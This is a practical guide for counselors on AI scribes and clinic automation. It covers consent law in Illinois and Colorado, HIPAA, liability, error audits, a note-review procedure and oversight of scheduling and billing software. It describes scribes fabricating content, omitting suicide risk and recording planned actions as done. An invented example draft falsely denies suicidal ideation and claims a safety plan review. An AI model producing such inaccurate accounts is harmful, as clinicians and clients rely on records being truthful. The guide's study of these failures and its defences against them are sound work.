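Before AI scribes, a counselor sorted this material as she wrote. She might put "discussed family conflict, practiced breathing exercise" in the progress note and keep her thoughts about Daniel's affair in a separate file. An AI scribe processes the whole session and may include the affair in the draft progress note. The statement would be accurate, but an insurer or covering colleague doesn't need to read it. When the counselor reviews the draft, she therefore has to remove true material that doesn't belong there as well as correct errors. Retitling the document "psychotherapy note" won't give a summary of symptoms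 any extra protection.

How HIPAA classifies the recording itself is less clear. Its definition of psychotherapy notes covers notes in any medium, so a counselor could argue that a recording she keeps separately documents the conversation and qualifies. But a raw recording isn't obviously a "note", and a transcript that the software stores in Daniel's chart doesn't qualify because it isn't kept separate. She should assume that he may be able to obtain such a transcript and that a court might order her to produce it. She should get his written authorization before using AI for her private notes or, more simply, keep them out of the software.

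### What the client has to agree to

Illinois and Colorado use nearly the same definition of consent, but Colorado's legislators settled some questions that Illinois left open.

| | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Use that requires consent | Supplementary support that involves recording or transcribing a session | Any AI recording or transcription of a session |
| Notice | In writing, that AI will be used and for what specific purpose | The same, in advance |
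| Form of consent | Written or electronic, specific, revocable | Written or electronic, specific, revocable |
| What doesn't count | General terms of use that mix AI with unrelated information, hovering over or closing a notice, agreement through deception | The same |
| Refusal or withdrawal | No express rule | Clinician may not deny therapy because of it |
| Repeat consent | No express rule | Only if the purpose or manner of use materially changes |

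Illinois requires consent to be "freely given" and "voluntary", so a counselor there who tells Daniel to accept the scribe or find another therapist risks not having valid consent. Because the state also doesn't accept agreement to general terms of use as consent, a signature at the end of an intake packet may not count if the AI clause appears among unrelated terms. A separate consent page with its own signature avoids this problem.

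Colorado doesn't define a material change. If a practice that used its scribe to draft notes now wants it to suggest treatment plans too, the purpose has changed and the counselor should ask for consent again. Keeping audio that the vendor used to delete is probably a change in the manner of use, but redesigning the app isn't. The consent requirement also covers existing clients, because the Colorado General Assembly applied it to the first use on or after the date the act took effect. A client whose therapist had been recording him since 2025 with only verbal consent should therefore have received a written notice and form before his first recorded session on or after that date.

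The Colorado act also requires clinicians to give clients written information, at first contact, about the act's limits on AI in psychotherapy. Clinicians could easily miss this rule, which, read literally, applies even to a therapist who takes notes by hand. National Law Review (2026) advises Colorado practices to add the notice to their intake materials and to start the consent process with the first use of a recording tool.

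A counselor shouldn't rely on Colorado's exemption for wellness tools to avoid the consent rule when using a scribe. The list of exempt tools includes "therapeutic session summaries" as well as therapeutic homework, so a vendor could add the required disclaimer and claim the exemption. But most of the other items are things clients use, such as journaling and meditation, and reading the list to cover scribes would leave the consent rule with almost nothing to govern.

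Neither state's consent rule covers a counselor who types a case summary into a language model after the session, because nobody has recorded or transcribed anything. This is odd from the client's point of view, since the summary may reveal as much as a recording would. The American Psychological Association goes further in its 2025 ethical guidance on AI in practice, asking psychologists to be open with clients about the AI tools they use, including their purpose, benefits and risks. Even where the law doesn't require it, the counselor should tell Daniel that she sometimes enters case summaries into a language model and what she leaves out of them.

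In Maine, clinicians who record sessions must also give clients written information about data collection and processing, according to Orrick. AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026) describes a duty to disclose how the provider will store, retain, train on and delete session data. This secondary summary goes further than Orrick's, but a form that covers all four points should satisfy both versions. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that Rhode Island has a separate notification act for health care providers who use AI, which took effect on 22 June 2026. A therapist there therefore can't assume that the mental health act contains all her duties.

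### Recording without consent

California has no consent statute specific to AI in therapy, because the governor vetoed SB 903. But state law has long required the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. In every state, the ethics codes of the American Psychological Association, the American Counseling Association and the National Association of Social Workers also require permission before recording clients.

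A lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, shows how this older law can apply to AI scribes. In November 2025, a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action alleging that Sharp used an AI scribe to record his medical visit without his consent. Yet his chart, according to the complaint, said he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. These are allegations about a medical visit, not therapy, but a practice should still make sure that its note template can't automatically insert a sentence about consent. The clinician should enter it herself after the client has answered.

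SB 903 would have allowed verbal consent if the clinician documented it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted written consent, arguing that it prevents misunderstandings and gives investigators something they can verify. The board has the better argument. If the only evidence of consent is a line in the therapist's record, which an AI scribe may have written, the record can't settle a dispute about whether the client agreed.

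### What to put on the form

A consent form that would work in both Illinois and Colorado, and cover most of what a client might reasonably want to know, should include:

- that AI will record or transcribe the session, with the name of the product
- the specific purpose, such as "to draft my progress note", because "to improve your care" could mean anything
- what the vendor keeps, for how long, and who can see it
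- whether anyone may use the session to train software, with its own yes or no
- that the clinician reads and corrects each note before signing it
- that the client can refuse now or withdraw later without losing care, and how to do so
- what will happen to existing recordings after a withdrawal
- a signature and date for each person in the session, or for a legally authorized representative

The only details that Illinois and Colorado strictly require in the written notice are that AI is used and for what specific purpose. The client must also be able to revoke consent, which is hard to do if nobody has told him he can. The rest of the notice is good practice, and some of it is legally useful in Illinois, where consent must be informed. The counselor should leave out the promise to review each note if her schedule won't let her keep it.

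### When a client says no

If Daniel refuses, the counselor writes the note herself. She also has to make sure the software is set not to record him, since some video platforms and scribes can start automatically with the appointment. His refusal should appear wherever she or a covering colleague would start a recording. If one partner in a couple declines, she shouldn't record the session, because the software can't record only the partner who agreed.

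She might offer to dictate a summary after he leaves and let the software turn it into a note. Dictation doesn't record his session, so the consent rules in Illinois and Colorado probably don't apply. But some people refuse recording because they don't want a company to hold their story, and dictation sends it to the company anyway. She should ask him what he objects to before suggesting this.

A client can also withdraw consent to recording halfway through a session, perhaps before sharing something he has never told anyone. The counselor should stop the recording at once and finish the note by hand. Her signed notes from earlier sessions stay in the record, since clinicians generally have to keep treatment records for years. She can ask the vendor to delete the remaining audio and transcripts and confirm this in writing. If the vendor has already trained a model on them, deletion won't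 remove what the model learned, which is a good reason to keep training off by default.

Refusing the scribe can be harder on the clinic than on the client. If a practice has cut the gap between sessions from fifteen minutes to five because the scribe writes the notes, its staff have a reason to talk clients out of refusing. Colorado's ban on denying therapy wouldn't stop a tired counselor from sighing when Daniel says no. When clients decline, the clinic should leave their counselor enough time in the schedule to write notes by hand.

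### Keeping or deleting the audio

Deleting recordings protects clients because a thief can't steal the audio, a lawyer in a custody case can't subpoena it, and a curious employee at the vendor can't play it. A stolen recording of a client describing childhood abuse is also considerably worse than a stolen summary.

However, the counselor may need the audio to check the note's accuracy. A scribe like Berries keeps only the transcript, so she can catch places where the note departs from it but can't catch errors in the transcript itself. If Daniel says he has gone from fifteen milligrams of a drug to fifty, and the software transcribes both numbers as "fifteen", comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the mistake.

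A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the counselor has signed the note, with a firm limit of a few days, and then delete it. The limit gives her a reason to review notes while she still remembers the session. She may want to keep a few recordings longer for audits, but only if those clients have agreed to that use. She should also keep any recording that becomes relevant to a complaint or lawsuit, because deleting it then may be illegal and will look bad.

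If a vendor offers only immediate deletion of recordings, the counselor has to decide whether her memory and a transcript are enough to check the note. They might be enough for a client with mild anxiety if she signs the note ten minutes after the session. For a client at risk of suicide, she would do better to write the part about intent herself, because one wrong word there could matter.

### Who answers for an error

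Suppose the scribe leaves out Daniel's remark that his family would be better off without him. His counselor signs the note, and the colleague who covers her vacation doesn't know to ask about the remark. The counselor, the clinic that employs her and the company that made the scribe may each have contributed to the error.

The counselor has the clearest duty. Illinois gives her full responsibility for the output, and Colorado makes her responsible for reviewing it. The American Psychological Association's guidance leaves psychologists responsible for their professional decisions when they use AI. If she had the transcript and the time to read it but signed without looking, she should probably take most of the blame.

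A clinic may choose an AI scribe, turn off access to transcripts and give a counselor four minutes per note. California's legislators rewrote SB 903 several times to address this situation. In the June version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, clinicians were responsible for legal compliance only if they had picked the tool themselves. If the employer had required or authorized it, the employer was responsible for deploying it compliantly and directing staff to use it lawfully, while clinicians still had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. The July amendments kept the employer's duties but made clinicians responsible for compliance in every case, including use by anyone they supervised. Under those amendments, a counselor could have been disciplined for a setting that only her employer could change.

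The final, enrolled version of SB 903 fixed part of that. It would have barred a board from disciplining a clinician for a violation that resulted "solely" from a feature outside her control, if her employer had expressly or effectively required the tool. She would have been protected if the clinic's scribe began recording before clients had consented and she had no way to stop it, but not if she forgot to press a pause button. The protection would not have applied to a tool that the clinic merely allowed. It also covered only discipline and enforcement under the bill itself, so it would not have applied to a malpractice suit. In Daniel's case it probably wouldn't have helped the clinician, because she could have refused to sign a note she couldn't check.

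It is also doubtful that anyone would have enforced the employer's share of the duties. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences warned that it was unclear who had jurisdiction over employers. The final text let the director of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs choose the responsible agency when jurisdiction was unclear, but licensing boards mainly have power over the people they license, and a clinic does not hold a counseling license. The governor's stated objections were to the bill's breadth, not to this division of duties. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that the bill's author plans to reintroduce it, so the division may well return.

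The developer might also be at fault, for example if it released an update that it knew made notes shorter by dropping passing remarks. A Colorado clause gives clinicians limited protection in such cases. It provides that "nothing in this section" makes them liable for defects or failures attributable to the system's developer or deployer, and it leaves those companies subject to consumer protection law. But the clause covers only its own section of the state's consumer protection statute, which deals with misleading claims about AI. The duty to review outputs is in a different section, so the clause doesn't excuse a clinician who overlooks a defect she should have caught, nor does it shield her from a malpractice claim. A clinic that deploys the tool may also be a "deployer", in which case the clause points toward the clinic's liability.

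A developer's obvious defense in a case like Daniel's is that a licensed professional read and approved the note. In law, a superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. California's AB 2575 would have stopped those who develop, modify, select or deploy clinical decision support from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the output was such a cause. The governor vetoed the bill, so companies in California can still make that argument. Holland & Knight report that his objections concerned a different part of the bill, which protected workers from retaliation and gave the labor commissioner a role in judging their complaints. The argument has some force when the clinician could easily have seen the error, but a court should give it much less weight when the product hid the transcript or deleted the audio.

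A clinic can settle some questions of responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. Many software agreements limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the past year, or $1,188 for a scribe that costs $99 a month. A solo counselor is unlikely to negotiate a higher limit, though a large clinic might. Either can ask their malpractice insurer in writing whether the policy covers errors in AI-drafted notes.

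## Reviewing notes drafted by AI

A counselor who signs a draft note takes responsibility for every sentence in it, and she usually has only a few minutes to find the mistakes. Knowing how an AI scribe makes a note helps her find them, because each step tends to produce its own kind of error.

### From recording to note

Most scribes use speech recognition to turn the audio into text, then label who said what. A language model summarizes the labeled conversation and fits the summary into a template with headings such as "Risk" and "Plan". Scribes for social care work in much the same way. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English local authorities piloting software that records assessment meetings, transcribes them and summarizes them into standard forms.

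Speech recognition mishears words, and drug names are an obvious risk because many sound alike. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same medical consultations through three commercial scribes. One of the resulting notes replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Transcription tools can also add words nobody spoke, as NYU warns its researchers.

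Errors in an AI-drafted note can come from the interpreter rather than the software. In the simulated encounters in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors involved something the patient had said, and one scribe repeated eight of those and the other all ten. A counselor who doesn't speak the client's language can't catch such errors by replaying the audio. She would do better to repeat the important answers back to the client through the interpreter before the session ends.

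The next step, labeling speakers, can go wrong with a single client as well as with a couple. Suppose the counselor tells Daniel that some people with panic attacks start drinking to get through a bus ride, and the software labels the sentence as his. The note may then report that he drinks before taking the bus. The claim is plausible, so the counselor could easily miss the error.

Most fabrications and omissions probably arise in the summary. The language model has to leave out nearly everything in a fifty-minute session, and it lacks the context to identify a passing remark about a brother as important because of something Daniel said in March. It can also record an action that was only discussed as if it had happened. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician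 had given this advice during the visit. In another, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately switched to a wrist brace, and the note recorded that the thumb splint was applied. In therapy, a counselor might suggest a thought record, change her mind, and find it listed as homework.

Templates cause trouble because a scribe may fill an empty heading with text that nothing in the session supports. Two of the three scribes wrote physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where no physical examination was possible. When a patient's name was inaudible, it appeared in one note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a therapy template, a scribe may fill the mental status section with "affect flat, insight poor" although the counselor reached neither conclusion.

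*Beyond human ears* points out that AI scribes limited to audio can't capture body language or visible distress. If Daniel wipes his eyes and says "I'm fine", the draft will probably report that he is fine.

### How often the notes are wrong

The audit by Fox and colleagues is unusually open about its method. They collected 565 notes in June and August 2026, using recorded UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, US outpatient encounters, and scenarios they wrote themselves. An AI model searched every note for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error it found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a clinic's own records might have prevented. Two clinicians checked 33 of the surviving errors between them and confirmed 32.

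These rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is about what counts as an error. The team repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, and neither figure is the true rate.

It also matters whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Fox and colleagues, who describe the evaluation as vendor-affiliated, explain that the first figure is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second a share of those in the transcripts. Even at the 1.47% rate, about 36% of thirty-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination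 if the errors fell at random.

Omissions are the hardest errors to count, because a reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues found only 23%, which they attribute mostly to their panel's reluctance to say that a missing fact belonged in the note. The studies agree more closely on the share of notes with omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, compared with 15.4% in the 2026 audit. The physicians were rating their own notes, so they could report only the omissions they noticed.

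The public audit most relevant to therapists is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). It describes how 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors, therapists and other health professionals performed on two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 fabricated content, in some cases adding a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The accuracy of the notes had counted for only 4% of a vendor's score.

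Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit described 2024-era products and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He is right that the results are old. They may also make the products look better than they were, since vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times before choosing which note to submit. The 2026 audit found the same kinds of error in newer versions of commercial scribes, but it can't show whether those errors had become less common.

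Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes, and studies disagree about whether they or AI tools write better ones. UW Medicine reports that Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, with The Hospitalist reporting average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the AI scribes.

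*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from an outpatient service and found that the AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6). They were more thorough but slightly less accurate. The result may differ from the Veterans researchers' because their clinicians had nothing to do but write a good note, while the outpatient clinicians were in the middle of a working day. The outpatient comparison is probably closer to a counselor's actual choice, but 18 pairs are too few for firm conclusions.

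None of these error counts comes from psychotherapy, so they don't measure how often a scribe omits a hint about suicide from a fifty-minute session, confuses what a client fears with what he intends, or puts a private disclosure in the progress note. A counselor's sessions also contain fewer easily verified facts, such as doses, so her error rate could well be higher. There is little independent evidence even for medicine, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), an overview by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

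Social work is a closer comparison, but the evidence comes from interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used these tools. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that some had seen misrepresentations that could directly lead to harm, while others were less aware of the risks, so oversight was inconsistent. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, lists another of the study's findings, that local authorities evaluate the tools for efficiency and pay less attention to their effects on the people receiving care.

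### A review procedure

The order of the steps below matters, particularly writing from memory before reading the draft. No trial has shown that the procedure works. Fox and colleagues didn't test which errors clinicians catch before signing a note, so the steps are based on the kinds of error they and others found.

1. Write down the key facts from memory before opening the draft. These include anything about suicide, self-harm or violence, any change in medication, whatever was new this week, and what counselor and client agreed to do next. A few phrases are enough, preferably within minutes of the session. After reading a fluent draft, it is hard to be sure which details one remembers and which one has just read.

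2. Check the statements that could do the most damage, starting with risk and then medication, diagnosis, quotations and negations. The word "denies" deserves suspicion wherever it appears. In one of the audited notes, a patient who had reported inflamed knees denied any swelling or redness. Quotation marks promise the client's exact words, so the counselor should confirm the words or remove the marks. She should also check verbs in the past tense, because scribes sometimes record a plan as something already done.

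3. Look for what is missing by comparing the draft with the list from memory. A second AI program is not much help with this step. A companion paper by Fox's team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that language models checking notes against transcripts performed close to chance at detecting omissions, though they were good at detecting additions. The best method the team tried still missed 63% of the notes with an omission.

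4. Remove inferences the clinician did not make. "Resistant to homework" is a judgment, whereas "did not do the breathing exercise" is what the client said. The counselor can keep a judgment if she shares it and can say why. She should also watch for wording that plays down a problem. LSE, the London School of Economics, reports that AI summaries of care records were more likely to omit women's needs, or describe them in less serious terms, than similar needs in men.

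5. Compare doubtful passages with the recording, or with the transcript if there is no audio, though it may contain the same mistake. Some tools may store neither, as GAO notes. In that case the counselor should write only what she remembers, and if the point affects the client's safety, she should ask him.

6. Sign each note separately, once the other steps are complete. Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the Auditor General recommended that scribes enforce this.

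Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has a simpler rule for its social workers. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, says in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that staff must edit every note and that line managers provide further quality assurance. Compulsory editing stops people from filing a draft untouched, but changing a comma satisfies the rule, and a correct draft needs no edit. Requiring the list from memory is more useful, and a supervisor can ask to see it.

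### An invented example

The exchange, draft and corrections below are invented. Daniel takes sertraline, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for panic. Near the end of a session, his counselor asks about suicide.

1. She asks Daniel whether he has thought about killing himself this week.
2. "Not killing myself," he says. "On Tuesday I thought I'd rather not wake up."
3. She asks whether he has a plan to end his life now, or any intention of doing so.
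4. He says, "No. I had a plan two years ago, but not now."
5. She asks what happened two years ago.
6. "I'd saved up some tablets," he says. "I told my sister before I took any, and she got rid of them."
7. She asks whether he has any tablets at home now.
8. "Only the sertraline. I stopped taking it on Sunday because it made me feel sick."
9. She asks whether the doctor who prescribes it knows.
10. "Not yet," he says. "I'll call her tomorrow."

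The scribe produces this draft:

> Client denies suicidal ideation, plan or intent. No history of suicidal behavior. Continues sertraline with mild nausea. Contacted prescriber about side effects. Affect flat; minimizes distress. Reviewed safety plan and provided crisis line number.

The middle column is the corrected note.

| AI draft | Corrected note | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Client denies suicidal ideation, plan or intent. | On Tuesday, client thought he would "rather not wake up". Denied thoughts of killing himself this week. Denied current plan or intent. | Clinicians generally treat a wish not to wake up as passive suicidal ideation, so the blanket denial is false. "Current" matters because he described a past plan. |
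| No history of suicidal behavior. | Two years ago, client had a suicide plan and saved up tablets. He told his sister before taking any, and she disposed of them. | The draft omits the plan and invents a reassuring history. Saving tablets was a preparation for suicide. |
| Continues sertraline with mild nausea. | Client stopped sertraline on Sunday because it made him feel sick. He still has tablets at home. | The draft reverses what he said about taking the drug. It also omits the tablets, which matter because his earlier plan involved tablets. |
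| Contacted prescriber about side effects. | Client has not told his prescriber. He says he will call her tomorrow. | The draft records an intention as a completed action. |
| Affect flat; minimizes distress. | (Deleted) | The counselor made neither judgment. If she noticed something about his manner, she can describe it in her own words. |
| Reviewed safety plan and provided crisis line number. | (Deleted) | Neither happened in the session. |

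Every sentence in the draft is the kind of thing counselors write, so nothing looks odd to someone who wasn't in the room. A colleague covering for the counselor would find it reassuring. If the counselor had jotted down "past plan, tablets, off sertraline" before reading the draft, she would have caught the most dangerous errors without opening the recording.

Deleting the last sentence, which records a safety plan review, corrects the note. But reading that sentence should also make her realize that she didn't review a plan with Daniel. She should call him that day, work through a plan with him, and discuss what to do about the tablets at home. She should then record the call as a separate entry with its own date and time. Adding it to the session note as though it had happened there would be the same kind of error the scribe made, recording something that didn't happen in the session.

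### Whether review uses up the time saved

One objection is that nobody will do all this, because people buy scribes to spend less time on notes. Two randomized trials give some idea of how much time a scribe might save, at least for physicians.

In the trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (NEJM AI, 2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The main outcome was the change in time spent writing each note (HealthDay, 2025). 24x7 reports that physicians using Nabla cut their documentation time by nearly 10% compared with the control group, and that both products showed potential benefits for burnout and work-related stress.

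The trial provides much less evidence about safety. It covered more than 48,000 visits with a scribe, but Fox and colleagues point out that the researchers learned about errors from a survey and didn't audit the notes. The survey would have missed any errors that physicians didn't notice. UCLA Health also reports the researchers' caution that the study was short and took place at one academic medical center.

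A second trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians start using the tool at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation and were less exhausted, and that note quality did not decline. Professional fulfillment rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. In remarks published by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote an editorial on both trials, puts the time saved across three products at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He says some of these figures may be too high because they rely on usage data from the electronic record system. He is more confident that scribes reduce burnout.

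Savings of that size leave little time for extra work. A counselor with six sessions a day would save less than four minutes per note if she saved 22 minutes a day, and just over one minute if she saved 7. The times measured in the trials presumably include the checking physicians already did, so a stricter review would reduce the savings. Therapists may save more or less, since they see fewer people and write different notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews suggest that savings can vary widely. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, told CELCIS's audience that some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

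*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues that a clinician can delete a false statement, but to repair an omission she has to notice it and reconstruct the missing part from memory, which is much of the work the AI scribe was meant to spare her.

The procedure above limits review time because she checks the recording only for doubtful passages. Comparing every line with fifty minutes of audio would take longer than writing the note herself. Suppose she needs ten minutes to write a note by hand, and five to list the key facts and check a draft. She saves five minutes on an ordinary session, but after a session like the one with Daniel, she could easily spend those minutes replaying his answers. Writing the risk section herself is then probably quicker as well as safer.

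If the scribe saves no time once the five-minute review is counted, the counselor should stop using it or accept that she is using it for another reason, such as being able to look at her client instead of a notepad. That is a respectable reason, and social workers in Dumfries and Galloway and in the institute's interviews reported feeling more present in meetings. She should not cut the review to save time, and she needs her employer to leave her enough time to do it. Morgan says he was clear from the start that the council would not use the time saved to give social workers more cases.

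A different objection is that writing the note is part of the treatment. A counselor who has to explain in two sentences why Daniel stopped his exercises may notice that he stopped in the week his wife began traveling for work. An AI scribe could report both facts accurately under different headings, and the counselor could approve each without connecting them. If she stops writing notes, she may also lose one of the few times in the week when she thinks about Daniel without having to respond to him.

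Writing a note by hand seems to help a clinician think about a case, but much more in some sections than in others. Nobody gains insight from typing the session length or the name of a breathing exercise, and plenty of handwritten notes contain little more than "client engaged, continue plan". The thinking happens mostly in the assessment, where the clinician explains what she believes is going on, and in the plan that follows from it. She can let the scribe draft the account of what was said and write those two sections herself before reading the software's suggestions for them. Trainees should probably write whole notes by hand for a while, since they are still learning which of a client's statements to include.

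## Supervising scheduling, reminders, intake and billing

A counselor signs perhaps six notes a day, all for sessions she attended. Scheduling software produces far more output, nearly all of it trivial. In a clinic where ten counselors each hold 25 sessions a week, a booking, a confirmation, a reminder and a claim for every session add up to 1,000 items a week. Approving them all at 20 seconds each would take about five and a half hours.

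A clinic could pay staff to approve every message before it goes out, but it would get little for the money. After approving 300 correct reminders in a row, hardly anyone reads the next one. A client who cancels at nine in the evening would get no reply until the office opened. Approval also covers only the messages the software sends, and the most dangerous message is likely to be a client's reply.

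It makes more sense to limit what the software may do, have it pass certain cases to a person, and check its log afterwards. The limits matter most, because they prevent errors without anyone having to notice them. For example, the software can't book an appointment during a counselor's lunch hour if it can book only the slots she has opened, and it can't give advice if it can send only four fixed texts.

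A rule for escalating a case to staff needs a trigger, a named recipient and a deadline, all of which "Alert staff if concerned" lacks. The log should show the client's message, what the software did about it, and whether a person took over. Whoever samples the log has to include cases the software handled alone, because a manager who reads only the escalated cases can count false alarms but can't find cases the software missed.

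| Task | The software may | It passes to a person | Someone later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and cancellation | Book, move or cancel one session at a time in open slots | Two cancellations in a row, cancellation of all future sessions, any mention of health or safety | 20 random changes a week against the clients' messages |
| Reminders | Send fixed wording to a number the client has confirmed | Any reply that isn't purely about logistics | Random replies the software handled alone |
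| Waiting list | Offer a free slot to whoever has waited longest and can attend | Any reason to change the order | The longest waits, and average waits by race, age and language |
| Intake forms | Collect contact details, give a fixed questionnaire, add up the score | Any answer about self-harm or violence, any description of symptoms | Random forms, including those with low scores |
| Billing codes | Fill in the claim and propose a code | Every code, before the claim goes out | Each code's share of claims by month, and 20 claims against session times |

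These are suggestions, since the state laws aren't this detailed. The sample size of twenty is based only on what one person can read in half an hour, and finding no errors in a sample that small doesn't rule out serious ones elsewhere. Colorado's duty to review outputs also covers administrative support, so a clinic there should have a licensed clinician do the sampling and ask the licensing board whether sampling is enough.

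Cancellations are on the list because a client who cancels every future session may be ending treatment. The software would process this like any other calendar change, but his counselor should hear about it the same day. The software should also never close a client's file because he has missed too many appointments.

### Predicting who won't come

Some scheduling systems estimate each patient's risk of missing an appointment and double-book those with the highest risk. If two patients share a slot and each has a 40% chance of missing it, both will turn up 36% of the time, assuming their decisions are independent, compared with 81% if each has a 10% chance. Double-booking high-risk patients therefore causes less waiting overall, but it makes the same people wait repeatedly.

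In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), Michele Samorani and colleagues used data from a specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than its other patients. Under the standard method of combining no-show predictions with overbooking, Black patients would have waited about 30% longer than other patients. The team then changed the program's goal to minimizing the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest. This eliminated the gap with no significant loss of efficiency.

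The study is several years old and looked at medical visits. But a better prediction model wouldn't necessarily help, because it could select the same patients for double-booking more reliably.

*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates* (2023), by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at a Cleveland health system, describes a randomized trial in which staff telephoned patients whom a model had identified as likely to miss their visit. The calls reduced missed appointments, and the reduction was larger among Black patients.

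A therapy practice has even more reason to prefer the telephone. If two clients come for the same fifty-minute session, one of them probably goes home without being seen, whereas a patient double-booked for a ten-minute medical visit just waits.

California's SB 503 requires providers to monitor for effects such as reduced access to care for particular groups, according to Holland & Knight. But the law covers only clinical decision support, so software that only chooses which appointment slots to double-book may fall outside it. Any clinic can still use its own appointment log to compare waits between groups.

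### Billing codes the session doesn't support

US insurers pay for individual psychotherapy by time. The standard codes are 90832 for 16 to 37 minutes, 90834 for 38 to 52, and 90837 for 53 or more. Suppose Daniel books an hour, arrives late and spends 47 minutes with his counselor. Software that takes the session length from the calendar will propose 90837 instead of 90834, and the claim will be false.

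Comparing the code with the note may not reveal this, because if the same product drafted both, the note may also give the length as 60 minutes. The counselor needs a record that the software didn't write, such as the start and end times of a video call or times she wrote down herself.

If a scribe records a safety plan review that never happened, the invented sentence might also help justify billing a crisis code, which pays more than an ordinary session. Insurers also want a diagnosis, and the software may propose panic disorder because Daniel mentioned panic attacks. Choosing a diagnosis is a therapeutic decision, and the label may stay in his insurance records for years, so his counselor has to choose it herself before anyone files a claim.

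Billing is the one task in this group where a counselor can practically approve each item. Each session produces one claim, the counselor is already reviewing the note, and checking the code takes seconds if the session times are on the same screen. Nevada requires providers to review AI output for billing. The federal False Claims Act, which covers claims to Medicare and Medicaid, applies to people who recklessly disregard whether a claim is true, so a counselor who routinely accepts codes without reading them would have a poor defense.

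She could still miss a pattern that builds up over hundreds of claims. If 90837 rises from 30% of a clinic's claims to 55% in the month after it installs the software, and sessions haven't become longer, someone should pull twenty claims and compare them with the session times. The clinicians may have underbilled before, but it is more likely that the clinic is overbilling now.

Some insurance claims should not be filed. Under HIPAA, a client who pays for a session in full can require the provider not to tell her health plan about it. If billing software files the claim automatically, the insurer may mail a statement to the policyholder, who could be the husband she is thinking of leaving. The software needs a setting that blocks claims for such clients, and a person should test that it works.

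### A reply to a reminder

On Tuesday evening, the software reminds Daniel of his Thursday session. He replies, "No point. I won't be around by then." A scheduling program could easily treat this as a cancellation, free the slot and thank him for letting the practice know.

One way to prevent this is to have software search replies for signs of danger. It would probably catch "I want to kill myself", but it might miss Daniel's message and raise an alarm about a client who wrote "I nearly died of embarrassment". In Illinois, it might also break the ban on detecting mental states.

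A safer design has the software handle only a few kinds of message, such as a confirmation, a cancellation or a request for another time, and pass everything else to a person. The software then only has to recognize requests about appointments, not signs of despair. A message that contains anything more must also go to a person, because a client may write, "Can we move Thursday? I've been up three nights thinking about ending it." As a result, a receptionist will read many messages that need no action, such as "thanks!"

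During office hours, the receptionist should read these replies within a few minutes and take anything that suggests a safety risk straight to Daniel's counselor. If the counselor is in session, it goes to the clinician on duty, who phones Daniel at once. If nobody has acknowledged the alert after ten minutes, it goes to a second named clinician.

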